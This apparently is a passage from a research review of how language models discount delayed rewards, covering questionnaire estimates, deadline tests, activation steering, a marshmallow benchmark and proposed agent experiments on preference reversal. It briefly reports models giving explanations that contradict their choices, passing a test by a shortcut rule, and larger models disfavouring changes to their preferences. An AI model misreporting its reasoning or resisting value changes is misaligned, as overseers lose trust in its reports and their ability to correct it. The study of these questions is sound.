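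Smaller models' discounting looks less orderly. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families with choices such as $11 today or $25 in seven days. A longer wait should require a larger premium, but only Qwen3-8B clearly showed this pattern. For Qwen3-4B, which is half the size, longer waits required smaller premiums. Reasoning in writing before answering made models more consistent on general tests of rationality, but most still had no orderly discount curve.

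Some of these questions delayed both rewards. A model might choose between $20 today and $25 in two weeks, and then between $20 in two weeks and $25 in four. Different answers to the two questions would be the kind of one-day reversal that Kirby and Herrnstein found in people. But the formula that Tak and colleagues fitted uses only the premium and the time between the rewards, so it gives the same result for both questions.

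*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a 27-question form from Kirby's research, which had compared heroin users with other people. It estimated the discount rate, k, at 0.0025 per day for Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude, compared with 0.013 for people who didn't use heroin. At these rates, a reward loses half its value after 400 days for Qwen3-4B, 625 days for the other models and 77 days for the people. The paper describes the models' discount rates as three to eight times lower than human ones. The ratio is between five and eight, except when the prompt told Qwen3-4B to answer as a heroin user, which lowered it to three.

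### The same model asked in different ways

These low rates depend on the method. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also kept each immediate sum and delay fixed and varied the later sum until a model's answer changed. For Qwen3-4B, this gave a median k of 0.018, about seven times the questionnaire figure and higher than the human one. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, they found no switching point for 17 of the 27 questions. In one, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week. In another test, with the heroin-user prompt, it chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but chose the later sum when it was $925. Its reasoning supported taking the $47 both times.

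*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether instructions could change the time preferences of twelve models. Each model compared 20 cents in four weeks with a sum in one week that fell from 20 cents to 13 over eight questions, and gave the number of the first question where it would choose to wait. The researchers converted this number into a discount factor and compared the factors when the model was told to be "future-oriented" and "present-oriented". The largest possible difference between the two factors was 0.33, and only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to it. GPT-4o tended to discount more when told to be future-oriented. Since neither payment was immediate, the task couldn't detect the β penalty of beta–delta discounting.

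Mazyaki and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's answers to the same question varied almost as if it were choosing at random. This seems to conflict with the smooth hyperbola in *Utility Engineering*. The different amounts and prompts may explain the discrepancy. *Utility Engineering* also combined many answers to estimate each point on the curve, and an average can be smooth even when the individual answers are not.

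### A test with deadlines

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models take a deadline into account. They gave each of 30 models 960 prompts offering $20,000 in six months or a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Most prompts stated a date by which the investment had to serve its purpose. If that date was one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 would arrive in time. The researchers called a model coherent if it chose the $20,000 in these cases. A model choosing at random would do so half the time.

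Only frontier models, the most capable ones from the large developers, scored between 95% and 100%. They included Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3. The table also shows how often some models chose the larger sum when the prompt gave no deadline.

| Model | Coherent with a deadline of 1–5 years | Chose the larger sum when it came second in the prompt | Chose the larger sum when it came first |
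|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 50% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 100% | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 100% | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | About 100% | 92% | 83% |

With a deadline of one to five years, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 nearly always chose whichever option was presented first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled these deadlines well, but without a deadline its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. A model's answers could also change with the wording of the scenario, such as whether it described the decision as a committee's or a personal choice. Across eight such descriptions, some models' preference for the larger sum varied by more than 20 percentage points.

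The researchers suspect that Claude models passed by simply taking the earlier payment whenever the deadline was less than ten years away. This rule always gave the right answer because the larger sum always arrived in ten years. Varying the payment date would show whether a model compares it with the deadline. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can use a deadline in its prompt, because no deadline gets closer during the test.

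### Changing the preference from inside

A model processes text in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a pattern in these numbers that distinguished short-term from long-term answers in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They added the pattern to the numbers while the model was running, a technique called steering. At the best setting, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Subtracting the pattern made short-term answers more likely. In open-ended writing, steering shifted the model's advice between dealing with urgent problems and planning strategically. Stronger steering made the writing worse. The researchers describe their evidence as suggestive.

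*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) extends the method to financial advice. The researchers derived a similar pattern from short-term and long-term answers in words, then applied it when a user asked whether to take one sum now or another later. They varied the dollar amounts but kept the ratio between the two sums fixed, which separates the effect of the ratio from that of the amounts.

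### Waiting for a marshmallow

Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite choose in each simulated minute whether to wait or eat a marshmallow, which earned one point and ended the run. Waiting until the end, after about twenty minutes, earned two points. The model ate the marshmallow in 24.1% of the 19,200 runs, and did so at the first opportunity in 12.5% of all runs.

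Much of the temptation came from the prompts, which usually gave the model an age and an attitude to sweets. The odds of eating in any minute were 66 times as high for a child as for an adult, and about 33 times as high for a character who craved sweets as for one with a neutral attitude. When Manakina and colleagues removed both the age and the attitude, the model nearly always waited. It was more likely to eat when it saw other agents' choices, and also when it had to question itself before each decision.

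This experiment comes closer to a conflict over time than a questionnaire does, but it can't produce the preference reversal that Ainslie describes, because the marshmallow was available from the start and only the larger reward came nearer. With D minutes left, a hyperbolic discounter compares 1 point now with 2/(1 + kD). The second value rises as D falls, so someone who waits at first has even more reason to wait later. The same is true of an exponential discounter, so both should eat immediately or never. Yet in nearly half of the runs that ended in eating, the agent ate after the first decision. Random variation in the model's replies might explain this, and in some runs the agent might have been influenced by seeing others eat. The passing minutes were also only described in the prompt.

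### Why a hyperbola is not enough

A model may answer like a hyperbolic discounter because its training text describes people who discount that way. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked one model how it had determined where to switch, it replied that it had used "a model of common human decision-making". This is weak evidence, because a model's explanation may not match the process that produced its answer. In one of the heroin-user tests, for example, Qwen3-4B wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then chose to wait for $280.

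Even if an agent had learned its impatience by imitating people, it might still abandon a long project for a quick result. But a model can describe how people choose between sums of money without making its own decisions that way, so researchers also need to observe what it does when the outcome affects its own task.

The other problem is that no time passes between the answers. The model doesn't wait for a payment or receive one. Even so, a model that isn't trained further nearly meets Halevy's condition of time invariance, which people may not meet. If it receives an identical prompt next month, it has the same chance of giving each answer. A model whose answers were truly hyperbolic would therefore reverse some choices if a researcher asked again in a new conversation when the smaller reward was near.

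However, such a model would have no memory of its plan. During a long task, an agent usually has a record of what it decided and why, which might keep it to the plan. If the conflict disappears whenever the agent can read that record, it would be easy to prevent, so researchers would have to test whether it persists.

### What would show a conflict?

To test for reversal, researchers could give an agent a programming job of several hundred steps. At step 300, the agent could submit a quick partial repair for a small reward, or continue to step 400 and submit a complete one for a larger reward. The researchers would ask for its plan at step 50 and observe its choice at step 300, without giving it new information about either repair. They would need many runs because a model's replies vary by chance. If the agent shows reversal, it should switch to the quick repair more often than away from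 it. In other runs, the researchers would ask again at step 100, when both rewards were still distant. If the agent switched just as often at that point, it might only be losing track of its plan.

The size of the rewards also matters. An agent with a k of 0.0016 per day would prefer $100 now to a larger sum in thirty days only if the later sum were less than $104.80. With the human k of 0.013, the limit would be $139. A very patient agent would therefore reverse its choice only when waiting brought a small gain, so a test that offered only large gains would miss the conflict.

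Another sign of conflict would be an agent giving up points to limit its own later choices. The researchers could let the agent give up a few points at step 50 to remove the option of a quick repair. They should also offer some agents a useless version that takes the same points but leaves the quick repair available. Ainslie used a similar control with his pigeons. If an agent gives up points only for the version that works, it probably expects to be tempted. If it doesn't give up points, it may be consistent or naive about its later choices.

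Mazeika and colleagues came closest to this test when they asked models to rate futures in which their preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their stronger preferences. But the models had no way to prevent the change, and the researchers say the results don't show that current models actively resist changes to their values. Researchers could use the same test for preferences that depend on context. A model that gives different answers when the wording changes has conflicting interests, in Ainslie's sense, only if it would act in one context to prevent its choice in the other.

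Researchers could use steering to create a known conflict by making an agent patient when it plans and impatient when it chooses, and telling it about the change in advance. If the agent still didn't use an effective commitment device, then not using one in an ordinary task would be poor evidence that it had no conflict.

The bargaining account also predicts that bundling choices will make an agent more patient. Researchers could test this by asking it to choose once for ten similar jobs or separately for each. They would have to keep the total reward the same and avoid hinting that patience was the right answer, since models are trained to follow instructions. Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave tasks with many turns to future work, noting that a model's representation of time may change from one turn to the next.

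Researchers could test the effect of precedent more directly in an agent than in a person. They could copy an agent partway through a series of jobs and change only its record of the previous choice, so that one copy appeared to have waited and the other to have taken the quick reward. Any difference in what the copies did next would come from the record. But language models tend to continue patterns in the text they read, which could also explain the difference, so a third copy's record should attribute the quick choice to another agent. If Ainslie's recursive self-prediction applies, the quick choice should have more effect when the record presents it as the agent's own.
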